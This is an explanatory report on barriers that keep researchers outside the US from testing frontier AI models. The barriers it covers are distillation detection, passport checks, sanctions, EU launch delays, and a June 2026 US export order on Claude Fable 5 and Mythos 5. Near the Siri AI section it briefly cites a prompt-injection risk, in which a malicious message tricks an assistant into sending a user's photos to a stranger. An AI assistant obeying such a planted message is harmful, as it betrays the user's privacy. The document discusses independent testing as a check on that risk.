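Anthropic's efforts to detect distillation can also affect researchers who are allowed to use Claude. In February the company listed the signs of distillation as a huge volume of requests in a few narrow areas, with highly repetitive structures and content that would be valuable for training. Apart from the scale, benchmarks fit that description. In October, according to TMTPost, Anthropic described a two-stage detector with a false-alarm rate below 0.1% and reported that it had banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, some less than two hours after the activity began. At that rate, a tester who sends 10,000 innocent requests should expect fewer than ten false alarms. But the rate for testers may be higher if Anthropic measured it on ordinary traffic, which looks much less like distillation than benchmark traffic does. Anthropic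 may also restrict or close accounts that persistently try to extract the model's reasoning, which some safety researchers study.

Anthropic began identity checks in April 2026. It uses an outside service, Persona, which asks for a photograph of an identity document and a scan of the user's face. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* lists passports, driving licences and national identity cards "from most countries" as acceptable. Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* reported that a new privacy policy, in force from 8 July, allowed such checks for the Free, Pro and Max plans but did not apply to business subscriptions. Techzine suggested that Anthropic might be preparing to bring back its newest models after the US government's June order against foreign use, but that can't be the original reason for the checks, which started two months before the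 order.

A passport is good evidence of nationality but weak evidence of where someone lives or who employs them. In late October, Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned* (2026) described complaints from Russians abroad who had lost their accounts immediately after uploading a passport. One was a paying user living in New Zealand, a supported country, on a four-year visa. Others were in Georgia and Armenia. A user in Georgia published a letter in which Anthropic's security team referred to "a large number of signals" of policy violations without naming any. Meduza noted that the regional policy does not mention citizenship and Anthropic had not commented.

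Chinese citizens reported mixed results. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) describes one user who passed a check on 31 October but lost the account after a second review on 12 November, and others who kept their access after showing a Chinese passport. These cases suggest that Anthropic has no blanket ban on Chinese passports. It may treat a passport as one of several clues to location, which would fit reports that Russians without a residence permit in another country lost their accounts. Outsiders cannot tell how common such closures are, because Anthropic had published no totals by 12 November and people who pass a check have little reason to post about it. A Chinese postdoctoral researcher in Auckland can therefore be entitled to use Claude and still not know whether her account will last until the end of an experiment.

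The confusion grew in November. Kommersant's *Anthropic ужесточила правила доступа к Claude для компаний из России* (2026) and other Russian reports said that Anthropic would cut off Russian-controlled organisations, including those using cloud platforms, from 12 November. The date came from Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), which presented most of its changes as clarifications. Meduza compared archived versions of the regional policy from May and November and found them identical. The users' reports suggest that enforcement had nevertheless become stricter.

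### Whether OpenAI and Google followed

OpenAI did not adopt an ownership test and still defines API access by a list of countries and territories. ByteDance's large purchases of OpenAI's models through Microsoft would be hard to reconcile with a rule like Anthropic's. However, OpenAI has tightened its control over intermediaries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026), third-party services that give users direct access to its models need approval starting on 20 November 2026. That requirement concerns who resells the models rather than who owns the customer. Google also limits its Gemini API by region and does not appear to have announced an ownership test.

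The Singapore laboratory with the 60% Chinese-controlled shareholder can therefore probably rerun a benchmark on GPT-6 Astra, as long as it works from Singapore. It is not allowed to do so on Claude Fable 5.2, and there is no downloadable version of Claude for it to study instead.

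## Sanctions and scientists in Iran, Cuba, Russia and other listed countries

OpenAI and Anthropic exclude China by choice, but they have much less choice about Iran, Cuba and North Korea because US sanctions bar American companies from selling most services there. The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) runs these sanctions, which are separate from the export controls that interrupted access to Fable and Mythos in June 2026.

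### How sanctions reach an AI service

OFAC's *Sanctions Programs and Country Information* explains that a sanctions programme can be comprehensive or selective. Comprehensive programmes, usually called embargoes, forbid nearly all trade with a place. In late 2026 they apply to Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Crimea and the Russian-held parts of Ukraine's Donetsk and Luhansk regions.

Embargoes apply to services as well as goods. If GPT-6 Astra answers a prompt from a laboratory in Tehran, OpenAI has exported a service to Iran. Running the model in an Irish data centre would make no difference, because the Iran rules apply to American companies wherever they operate. Iranian laboratories therefore have no equivalent of the Azure route that Chinese companies used. The rules also apply to individuals, so a professor in California who runs prompts for a colleague in Tehran may be exporting a service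 herself.

The Iran embargo depends mostly on where the customer lives, so it doesn't stop an Iranian doctoral student in Toronto from using the API. The Cuba rules also apply to Cuban nationals abroad until they settle permanently in another country.

Selective sanctions bar Americans from doing business anywhere with named people and organisations. In August 2022 the US government listed Skoltech, a technology university in Moscow that does a lot of AI research. If OpenAI opened its API to Russia, it would still have to refuse Skoltech access. Russia as a whole is not under an embargo, although in 2024 the Treasury barred US suppliers from providing it with cloud services for business-management and industrial-design software. A general-purpose model doesn't obviously fall into either category.

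The penalties give companies a reason to avoid doubtful cases. OFAC can fine a company that didn't know it was breaking the rules, and under most programmes the maximum for one violation is more than $350,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. A scientist running a benchmark might bring the developer only $200. OFAC also warns in its introduction to sanctions that it can usually penalise foreigners who give "material support" to someone on its list, so companies outside the United States have to be careful too.

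### Whether the exemptions cover a paid API

US law exempts personal communications from most embargoes, but only if they transfer nothing of value. A paid API fails that condition.

Another exemption protects "informational materials" such as books, films and news, so an Iranian scientist can read Anthropic's system cards. However, the Treasury excludes material that is not fully created at the time of the transaction, and a model's answer doesn't exist until someone asks for it. An American laboratory could publish its complete benchmark logs for colleagues in Tehran to study, but the exemption probably wouldn't let Anthropic sell them the queries they would need to rerun the benchmark.

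The most promising exemption applies only to Iran. In September 2022, during protests and internet blackouts there, the Treasury issued OFAC's *General License D-2*. A general licence is a standing permission that any company may use without applying. This one allows free and paid services "incident to the exchange of communications over the Internet". According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, OFAC added it to the Iran regulations in May 2024 and updated the list of covered services. The updated list, reproduced in *OFAC IRAN ITSR 31 CFR 560.540*, includes chat, collaboration platforms, e-learning and automated translation, but does not mention generative AI.

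That omission doesn't settle whether a service qualifies, because the Treasury describes the list in *OFAC iran FAQ 338* as illustrative. OFAC (2024) says that companies may charge for cloud services that qualify, but that payroll software generally does not qualify because it has too little to do with communication. A translation app built on Claude would have a good case for qualifying. Sending a model 66 command-line tasks and scoring the results seems to have a weaker case because, like payroll software, it has little to do with communication.

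The rule also permits cloud services that support any other exempt transaction, and Gibson Dunn (2022) noted that the Treasury applies this to news outlets because news is informational material. A research paper is informational material too, so a scientist could argue that an API used to produce one also qualifies. But hosting a finished article is very different from supplying an API for the experiment behind it, and a cautious company lawyer would probably not rely on the comparison.

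According to HSF Kramer's *OFAC Releases New Iran Internet Guidance* (2023), certain US academic institutions may provide some services and software, including educational technology, to students in Iran. Because that permission is for American universities teaching Iranians, it doesn't obviously help an AI company that wants to sell queries to an Iranian laboratory. Gibson Dunn also pointed out tighter limits on services to the Iranian government, which could affect state universities.

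The Iranian exemptions therefore probably don't cover a bare paid API used for testing, though the text is ambiguous. The Treasury added similar language on internet services to its Cuba rules in May 2024, and the same doubts apply there.

### Unsupported countries without an embargo

The developers' lists go well beyond the embargoes. The table compares OpenAI's and Google's API lists as of June 2026 with Anthropic's list from April.

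| Place | Country-wide US embargo | OpenAI API | Claude | Gemini API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuba, Iran, North Korea | Yes | No | No | No |
| Syria | Ended in 2025 | No | No | No |
| Russia, Belarus | No | No | No | No |
| Mainland China, Hong Kong | No | No | No | No |
| Venezuela | No | No | No | Yes |
| Afghanistan, Myanmar | No | Yes | No | No |
| Sudan | Ended in 2017 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ethiopia, Libya, Mali, Nicaragua, Somalia, Yemen | No | Yes | No | Yes |

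Eight of these places are missing from all three lists, but only Cuba, Iran and North Korea are under a country-wide embargo. All three companies are American and subject to the same sanctions, yet Google serves Venezuela, OpenAI serves Afghanistan, and both serve Ethiopia. This suggests that the law does not require companies to exclude those three countries.

OpenAI's list includes no reasons. Anthropic attributes its regional limits to "legal, regulatory, and security risks", a phrase broad enough to cover any country. It doesn't specify which risk applies to a computer scientist in Addis Ababa. Anthropic may be avoiding countries where many people or organisations are on the US list. Claude is unavailable in Afghanistan, Myanmar and the Central African Republic, which all have selective sanctions programmes. But Anthropic supports Serbia, even though the Balkans also have a programme.

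Google suggests that people in countries not on its list try the Gemini API through Vertex AI, its cloud service. That might help a university in Kabul, but the US embargo on Cuba would still apply to one in Havana.

Subsidised research programmes also exclude researchers in listed countries. OpenAI welcomes early-stage researchers from "all countries that are supported by our API", according to its *Researcher Access Program Application*. Anthropic's AI for Science programme, which gives selected researchers free credits, excludes legal residents of Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Myanmar, North Korea, Russia, Sudan, Syria and the occupied Ukrainian regions. This exclusion is based on residence rather than nationality, so an Iranian chemist who lives in Germany can apply.

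### Syria after the embargo

Access can return slowly after the law changes, as it has in Syria. According to OFAC's *Sanctions and Export Controls Relief for Syria* (2026), President Trump ended the country-wide sanctions programme by an order of 30 June 2025. In September 2025 the Commerce Department stopped requiring licences for US software with mainly civilian uses, and in December Congress repealed a law that had exposed foreign companies to sanctions for some kinds of business in Syria. Sanctions remain on former president Bashar al-Assad, his associates, drug traffickers and others on the Treasury's list.

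Syria also stayed on the State Department's list of state sponsors of terrorism until 24 August 2026. Iran, Cuba and North Korea are on the same list (Watkins, 2026, *US removes Syria from terrorism sponsor designation after 47 years*). Apple had cited Syria's designation as a reason some limits remained when it brought back its App Store there, according to The New Arab's *Apple products, App Store return to Syria amid US sanctions easing*.

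Google restored its services in Syria in stages. Daily Sabah's *Google services start resuming in Syria after years-long ban* reported in January 2026 that, according to communications minister Abdulsalam Haykal, each service needed legal approval, technical changes and testing before launch. Gemini followed on 9 September, 16 days after Syria left the terrorism list. *Google Gemini now directly accessible in Syria without VPN* (Deeb, 2026) carried the ministry's announcement, which did not mention the API. A scientist in Damascus can now spot-check Gemini's answers, but may still lack the API access needed to measure how often it refuses requests.

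Syria was still missing from OpenAI's API list in June 2026, almost a year after the embargo ended. Anthropic's science programme also still excluded Syria when Anthropic (2026) last updated its rules on 25 August, the day after the terrorism designation ended. One day is very little time to revise a policy, but the embargo had been over for more than a year.

Syrian users have asked OpenAI on its forum to explain the restriction. In *Request to Review and Enable OpenAI Services Access for Users in Syria*, one of them cited Treasury documents and asked whether a review was under way. Nobody from OpenAI appears to have replied there or in a similar thread, *OpenAI availability in Syria*. One participant suggested that OpenAI might need more infrastructure, but that is a weak explanation because customers can reach the API on servers abroad.

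Caution is a more plausible explanation. The digital-rights group EFF attributes the old restrictions in Syria partly to law and partly to companies' "cautious decisions" to avoid penalties. Access Now, another digital-rights group, argues that technology companies stay wary after legal restrictions are lifted. Their caution is understandable because sanctions have changed several times in 15 months and individual Syrians remain on the sanctions list. But Google faces the same legal risks and has made Gemini available there.

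### GitHub's licence for Iran

A company can also ask the Treasury for a specific licence, which permits one applicant to do something the sanctions otherwise forbid. GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share code, got one for Iran.

GitHub restricted Iranian users in July 2019 because of US sanctions. It tried to keep public repositories available, which its trade policy links to an exemption for personal communications. Private repositories and paid services were harder to fit under that exemption. In January 2021, GitHub's *Advancing developer freedom* (2021) announced a licence covering all its services in Iran, free and paid, for individuals and organisations. GitHub then began restoring the affected accounts. According to Slashdot's *GitHub Secures License To Operate In Iran* (2021), it was also seeking licences for Crimea and Syria.

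GitHub's chief executive, Nat Friedman, presented the service as an aid to free speech and the free flow of information, which the US government already said it wanted for Iranians. The Treasury let GitHub operate in Iran before the general licence of 2022 allowed any company to offer collaboration platforms there. It could likewise let one company offer an AI service in Iran before giving wider permission.

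An AI developer would find it harder than GitHub did to justify a licence. A model API mostly does work for the customer rather than connecting people with each other, as GitHub does, and the Treasury would worry about what else an Iranian institute might do with a frontier model. The developer could ease part of that worry by applying only for a few vetted research groups and capping their queries. It would also have to be willing to spend months on an application that would bring in almost no money, whereas GitHub at least regained a community of programmers.

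OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't mention a licence, or an application for one, on the pages where they list supported countries. This is weak evidence that none of them has applied, since the Treasury does not routinely publish applications.

### Accounts from people who lost access

There is little testimony, most of it from developers and campaigners, and none of it measures what scientists in Iran, Cuba or Russia have lost. A petition called *Demand OpenAI to Unblock Access for Syrian Developers and Students* claims that thousands of Syrians, including researchers, can't use OpenAI's tools, but it is advocacy and doesn't describe a particular study that failed. In the forum posts, people ask for access to education and software development, not for a chance to test OpenAI's claims. The Center for Human Rights in Iran's *U.S. Government, Companies Can Do More to Promote Internet Freedom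 in Iran* (2021) emphasised the harm that technology restrictions did to activists and dissidents, who depend on secure software.

A university in Tehran could not lawfully buy the thousands of queries it would need to compare Claude's refusal rates in Persian and English, and Anthropic left Persian out of its own tests. Persian speakers in supported countries can make that comparison, and a group in Kabul could test OpenAI's models in Dari, the Afghan form of Persian. Cuba's exclusion limits language testing less, because Spanish speakers in Mexico or Spain can run the same prompts. Russian speakers in Kazakhstan, which all three developers list as supported, can check Anthropic's published Russian-language results.

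## Late and missing model launches in the European Union

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all serve the European Union, so a scientist in Warsaw is much better placed to check their claims than one in Tehran. But developers have launched some models weeks or months later in the EU than in the United States, and have withheld a few from the EU altogether. European law rarely forbids a launch outright, so it is usually the developer who decides to delay or withhold a model.

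In June 2026, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, published *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, which covers 375 language-model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The four companies delayed or withheld 11% of these releases in the EU and 7% in the UK.

### What the study counted

GovAI counted a case when a model was released in the EU or the UK later than in the US, or not at all. It then searched public sources for the most likely reason and gave each case a primary cause, while accepting that there might be others. It describes its attributions to regulation as tentative.

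GovAI seems to have counted EU and UK cases separately in the study's total of 68 delays and non-releases, so a model delayed or withheld in both places appears twice. The EU's 11% of 375 is about 41 and the UK's 7% is about 26, which add up to 67 and match the total after allowing for rounding. The number of different models is probably closer to 41 than to 68, since a company with a reason to avoid the UK usually had the same reason to avoid the EU.

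The double counting also affects the figures on causes. GovAI attributes 56 of the 68 cases, or 82%, mainly to regulation. It attributes nine to other factors, such as limited computing power, missing language support or an unfinished product, which leaves three without a stated cause. If Meta kept a model out of the EU and the UK for one legal reason, that decision counts as two of the 56.

The 11% figure also doesn't account for how important the missing models were. The dataset averages nearly 12 releases per company per year, so it must include many minor models and variants, and each counts as much as a flagship. Europe's record is much better for the best models. GovAI looked at which model ranked first at each point in time on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. The UK never waited for the top model, and the EU waited only once, for the web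 app of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus.

Delays have also become less common. In the first five months of 2026, none of the four companies delayed or withheld a publicly released model in the EU or the UK. GovAI suggests that the companies now have better legal departments and more reason to sell everywhere, and that regulators have clarified how data protection law applies to language models. Some developers did limit their most sensitive models to selected organisations in those months. GovAI thinks US national security policy, which interrupted access to Fable and Mythos in June, may now be a greater barrier for Europeans than regulation.

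Markeviciute reported in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* that a GovAI study shows EU rules "stalling AI adoption". That goes further than the evidence, because GovAI compared release dates and did not measure how many people or companies used the models.

### Claude 3 Opus and the difference an API makes

Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in March 2024. People in the EU had to wait 71 days, until mid-May, to use it in the web app, but the API opened there at the same time as in the United States.

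Scientists could check most of Anthropic's claims about the model through the API. A laboratory in Paris could rerun the published benchmarks on the first day. At the launch price, a thousand questions of 500 tokens each, with answers of the same length, cost about $45.

The laboratory could not test the app. Refusal rates can differ greatly between the app and the API, as they did for Fable 5.1, so a rate the laboratory measured through the API in April 2024 could have been very different from what American users of the app were seeing. The delay was also harder on researchers who don't program. A legal scholar who wanted to ask twenty questions about French contract law would have needed help from a colleague, or a product another company had built on the API.

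A late consumer launch is a much bigger obstacle when the product has no API. Google introduced AI Overviews, the machine-written answers above its search results, in the United States in May 2024. Later that year, researchers at the Center for European Policy Analysis, a think tank, searched for "Artificial Intelligence and Copyright" from Washington and Brussels at the same time. They reported that the Washington search returned an AI summary, while the Brussels search returned ten ordinary links. According to *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts* (Jackson, 2025), Overviews reached the EU nine months after the US launch, and by April 2025 they appeared in only eight member states.

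To measure how often Overviews were wrong, a scientist in Brussels needed a colleague in the United States or a connection that appeared to come from there. She could have bought API access to Gemini, the Google model family behind Overviews, but she would have been testing a different system, without Google's search results or the instructions that turn them into a summary.

### Meta's Llama licence

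Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models. In July 2024 it announced that it would not release its upcoming multimodal version, which handles images, audio or video as well as text, in the EU. Meta blamed "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment" in a statement carried by SpaceWar. The text-only Llama 3.1 models remained available in Europe, according to *Meta Withholds Models From Europe*. Meta has the highest rate of delayed and missing releases in GovAI's data, at about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK.

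Meta added the EU exclusion to its terms in September 2024 with Llama 3.2. Its licence normally gives anyone the right to use, copy, modify and redistribute the model. For the multimodal versions, the acceptable-use policy withheld those rights from individuals domiciled in the EU and companies with their principal place of business there. The policy exempted end users, so a person in Amsterdam could still use a product that someone else had built with the model.

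Domicile means roughly a person's permanent home, so the rule did not depend on nationality or current location. It barred an American professor who had settled in Berlin from downloading the model, but not a French doctoral student who had settled in Montreal. The wording is less clear about universities, because a public university is not obviously a company, but most people who work at one are individuals domiciled nearby.

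The exception for end users was of limited help to scientists. It let them question the model through another company's product, subject to that company's instructions and filters, but not work with the weights directly. A group in London had the right to test how easily someone could strip the safeguards from the image model, while a group in Amsterdam did not. ITPro's *Meta won't release multimodal AI models in Europe* reported that Meta planned to release the models in the UK; British data protection law is similar to the EU's.

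The barrier was more legal than technical, since downloaded weights work the same in Amsterdam as in London. But a scientist who ignored the licence would have had the same trouble publishing her results as a researcher in Wuhan who uses a VPN.

Llama 3.2 included two text-only models that the restriction did not cover. Llama 4, released in April 2025, kept the restriction and had no text-only version, so researchers in the EU had no right to use any of its models. The restriction applies only to the European Union, so a laboratory in Oslo or Zurich could use Llama 4, although Jackson wrote that Meta released it everywhere except Europe.

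Llama 4's high ranking on LMArena, a website where people vote on chatbot answers, came from a version Meta had not released. This gave outsiders good reason to check Meta's claims about the model. Researchers outside Europe noticed the discrepancy within days, so Europe's exclusion did not hide it. The exclusion could matter more for claims that few groups have the skill or interest to check, such as how well the model handles images of Polish or Greek documents.

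### Legal risk, pressure or practical limits

GovAI identifies data protection as the main regulatory barrier, especially the rules on training models with personal data. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits how companies may use information about identifiable people, which training data usually contain in large amounts. GovAI found that models handling images, audio or live video faced greater barriers than text models, which is consistent with the pattern of Meta's restrictions.

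Shortly before its July 2024 announcement, Meta had a dispute with Ireland's Data Protection Commission over AI training data. In May it had sent more than two billion notifications telling Europeans that it would train its AI on their public Facebook and Instagram posts unless they objected. According to CEPA, Meta paused the plan after the commission said it violated the GDPR. The timing makes legal risk a credible reason for withholding the multimodal models, but annoyance with the regulator could also explain the decision.

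The evidence is better for Bard, Google's first chatbot, because the Irish regulator confirmed the delay. Google wanted to launch Bard in the EU in June 2023, after releasing it in the United States, the UK and more than 160 other places. CoinGeek quotes Graham Doyle, a deputy commissioner at the regulator, as saying that his office was still waiting for answers to its questions and that "Bard will not now launch this week".

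The UK comparison suggests that enforcement matters at least as much as the wording of the law. The UK kept most of the GDPR when it left the EU but had fewer delays. GovAI attributes the difference to the EU's more aggressive enforcement and slower clarification of the rules. Even in the UK, though, ten leading developers changed their data protection practices, or promised to, after the regulator intervened, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course*.

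CEPA reported that many European policymakers thought companies were deliberately slowing launches to undermine the new rules, while the companies said they were being prudent. Meta was lobbying at the time. In September 2024 it drafted an open letter, signed by more than 50 companies, warning that Europeans could miss out on technology available elsewhere. In February 2025, Jackson reports, Meta said it was prepared to take its complaints about EU regulation directly to the US president.

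The usual argument against the idea that companies withhold models to put pressure on the EU is that they lose a lot of money by staying out of a market of 448 million people. This is a good argument for paid products but a weaker one for Llama, because Meta gives the weights away and so loses little revenue by withholding them. That small loss doesn't show that Meta was applying pressure, since it also means a fairly small legal worry would have been enough to put the company off. Lobbying against a rule doesn't show it either, because a company that is really afraid of the rule will also campaign against it.

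Practical limits explain some delays, but data protection law is a more plausible explanation for why Claude 3 Opus was available in Europe through Anthropic's API before its consumer app. A company that builds a product on the API usually has the main responsibility for its users' data, whereas Anthropic has that responsibility for its own app. A shortage of computing power would have been a reason to hold back the API too, although the app might have brought far more traffic. The model's command of European languages can't have been the obstacle, because API customers could already use it in French or German. The data protection explanation fits the order of release, but that isn't evidence of Anthropic's reasoning.

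GovAI relied on public sources, so the 56 cases attributed to regulation may be too many, since a company looks better if it blames EU regulation than if it admits that its product isn't ready. But companies also often keep legal advice private and may describe a legal problem as a need for more preparation, which would make the count too low.

Outside commentators can also be wrong about why a launch is late. In 2024 OpenAI was slow to bring Advanced Voice Mode, a spoken version of ChatGPT, to the EU. The press pointed to the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, because it bans systems that infer people's emotions. But the law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) noted that the ban applies only in workplaces and educational institutions. It also took effect in February 2025, after OpenAI had announced the EU launch on 22 October 2024. OpenAI may still have been worried about the law.

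GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any release in its dataset. But the Act's rules for general-purpose models applied only during the last ten months of the period studied, and regulators could not enforce them until August 2026. *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported the researchers' warning that enforcement could create barriers later. John Lidiard, who co-wrote the study, told Markeviciute that policymakers should consider delays to model access when designing AI rules.

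Sébastien Pant of BEUC, which represents European consumer organisations, argued that people aren't missing out if a company can't guarantee that its product respects the law, because such a product isn't yet safe to release. This argument is reasonable for consumers but weaker for scientists, who may want to study a product because it might be unsafe. A research-only licence could serve both groups. Meta could have offered one to European universities for its multimodal models, although it would not have removed a legal objection to how Meta had trained them.

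### Siri AI on the iPhone

The most prominent delay since May 2026 involves Apple, which GovAI did not study. On 8 June, Apple presented Siri AI, a new version of its voice assistant. According to TechRound, it runs on models that Apple developed with Google from the Gemini family. The same day, Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) announced that Siri AI would not come to iPhones or iPads in the EU with that year's software, or to the Apple Watch, because the watch version needs a paired iPhone. Users in the EU would still get it on Macs and Apple's Vision headsets.

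Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU competition law for the largest digital platforms ("gatekeepers"). Under the DMA, Apple must give rival assistants access to the iPhone features that Siri can use, and a company that breaks the law risks a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. Apple said regulators' interpretation would let any assistant read messages, make purchases and control other apps without enough protection. It had proposed that rival assistants reach those features through a go-between called Trusted System Agent, which it wanted to introduce gradually over 18 months while Siri AI was already on sale.

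The European Commission rejects this account in its *EU Citizens Q&A*. It says that nothing in the law prohibits Apple from launching new products and that the decision was Apple's alone. According to the Commission, Apple made no concrete proposal that would have complied with the law and instead asked for an exemption of more than 18 months. ABC News covered the dispute in *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026).

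Both accounts describe a period of at least 18 months in which Siri AI would have been on European iPhones before rivals had equivalent access. Apple considered this a safe way to phase in the change. The Commission considered it an illegal head start under the DMA, although the DMA did not ban Siri AI itself.

Critics suspected that Apple was also using the delay to put pressure on the EU. *Siri AI (nicht) in Europa* (Nicolas, 2026) calls the unusually sharp press release more remarkable than the delay itself. Google's experience gives some support to the view that a company can launch first and work out the details with regulators. Google has the same duty on its Android phones, and Gemini was already available in Europe when the Commission proposed measures in April 2026 that would let rival assistants send emails or order food through Android apps, as Gemini can. But this doesn't show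 that Apple's security worries are false, because both companies might be exposing users to the same risk.

*Siri AI en Europe* (Lefebvre, 2026) reports that, as of 18 August, Siri AI still had no EU release date for iPhones and iPads. A researcher in Madrid can test the assistant's answers on a Mac, but can't check how it behaves on an iPhone sold for the European market, including whether a malicious message could trick it into sending someone's photographs to a stranger. Apple cites that kind of attack as its reason for restricting rival assistants, so independent tests of Siri AI on the iPhone would help show whether Apple's own assistant is any safer.

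## The US order of June 2026 against foreign use of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for everyone, which shut Europeans out far more abruptly than any late launch had. The order lasted 18 days. It grew out of a disagreement about how well Fable's safeguards worked, and very few people could test those safeguards while the order was in force.

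### From release to restoration

Anthropic released both models on 9 June. Anyone in a supported country could use Fable 5. Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, went to a few partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity.

Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June. The company now needed a licence to export Fable 5 or Mythos 5 "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to the letter's text in News Times (2026). Anthropic disabled both models for all customers that night. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed online.

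After two weeks of talks, Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June. It let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, including their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5, the public version, stayed unavailable for a few more days, even though it had more safeguards than Mythos 5.

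Lutnick ended the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, in a letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) said the company was still working with the government to restore access for the other Glasswing partners, including those abroad. Ending the licence requirement therefore did not automatically restore foreign partners' access to Mythos.

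### Why a ban on foreigners became a ban on everyone

Anthropic explained that the order took effect immediately and that it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time.

US export rules define a foreign person as any foreign organisation, or anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. The order therefore applied to a French postdoctoral researcher at Berkeley who was not a permanent resident. It also named every destination outside the United States, so it applied to Americans abroad, such as a Boston professor on sabbatical in Paris. Only citizens and permanent residents inside the country could lawfully have kept their access, and Anthropic would have had to identify them among what it described as hundreds of millions of users.

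They could not be identified by network address. The passport checks that Anthropic had begun in April would have solved only part of the problem, because a French passport doesn't show whether its holder is a permanent resident of the United States.

The API made the order harder to follow because Anthropic can see a company's account but usually not the employee behind a request. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) pointed out that the order could reach people who never log in to Claude, such as a foreign employee whose company's software sends prompts to Fable automatically. An American university that used the API would have had to keep its foreign doctoral students away from the model.

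In *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, Reddie (2026) acknowledges that the shutdown may also have served a political purpose. The outage for Americans made the order more noticeable in Washington. Even so, it is hard to see how Anthropic could have sorted its users by nationality on a Friday evening.

### The licence letter and the deemed-export rule

The order rested on the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. BIS usually controls a technology by publishing a rule that applies to every exporter. It can also privately notify one company, in an "is informed" letter, that it needs a licence for particular exports from then on. BIS can send these letters without consulting the public, and it had previously used them to block sales of advanced chips to China.

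Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the June letter. One is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. The other is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that permits interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Freifeld and Shepardson, in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, cite an export-control expert who said the department had never used the second power before.

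The ban on use by foreigners inside the United States depended on the deemed-export rule, which treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the country as an export to the country where that person most recently held citizenship or permanent residence. Under this rule, an engineer in Texas who shows a Chinese colleague a controlled jet engine design has exported it to China. On the government's reading, Anthropic would have exported Fable to France each time it let the French researcher at Berkeley use the model.

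### Whether answering a prompt is an export

But the French researcher receives an answer, not a copy of the model. The main legal uncertainty is whether providing an answer counts as a "release" of technology.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, by the law professor Rozenshtein (2026), distinguishes three things the government might be controlling. The model's weights are the clearest case, because they are the technology itself. However, the weights stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer sends a prompt, so a control on them would affect Anthropic's foreign staff but not ordinary users.

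The government might instead control dangerous outputs. The regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use other controlled items, so an answer that helps someone build a cyberattack tool could qualify. However, Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole and, as Mayer Brown notes, did not specify which controlled items they were needed for.

The third possibility, which the order assumed, is that any access to the running model counts as an export. It has the weakest support in earlier practice. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In a 2016 rule, it added that merely potential access to technology is not a release.

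Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the possible government reply that access might amount to a slow transfer of the technology, because customers can use it for distillation. The essay compares this with object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, even though a skilled person can partly reconstruct the human-readable source code from it. The comparison is good but not decisive, because the government could have quoted Anthropic's own complaints about Chinese developers.

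In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access to controlled technology. Critics of the order ask why Congress would need the bill if BIS already had that power. It is reasonable to infer that BIS lacked it, although legislators sometimes pass a law just to remove doubt.

The order's geographical reach is another weak point. The military-intelligence regulation applies to a defined group of countries, but the order covered Canada and Britain too. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person.

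The procedure is also disputed. Four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick on 18 June whether his department had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the 2018 Act sets out for emerging technologies (Office of Representative Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee that no interagency review had taken place and that "is informed" letters don't require one, according to S&P Global (2026). His answer covers the letters in general but doesn't settle whether the emerging-technology section has its own requirements.

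No court ruled on whether the order was lawful. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the order exceeded the government's authority. It dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Rozenshtein called the legal basis plausible on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter. Harvard Law Review's later essay calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat a user's exchange with Fable as a release. The essay deserves more weight because it draws on the published text, but the government never had to present its full argument.

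### What outsiders could test

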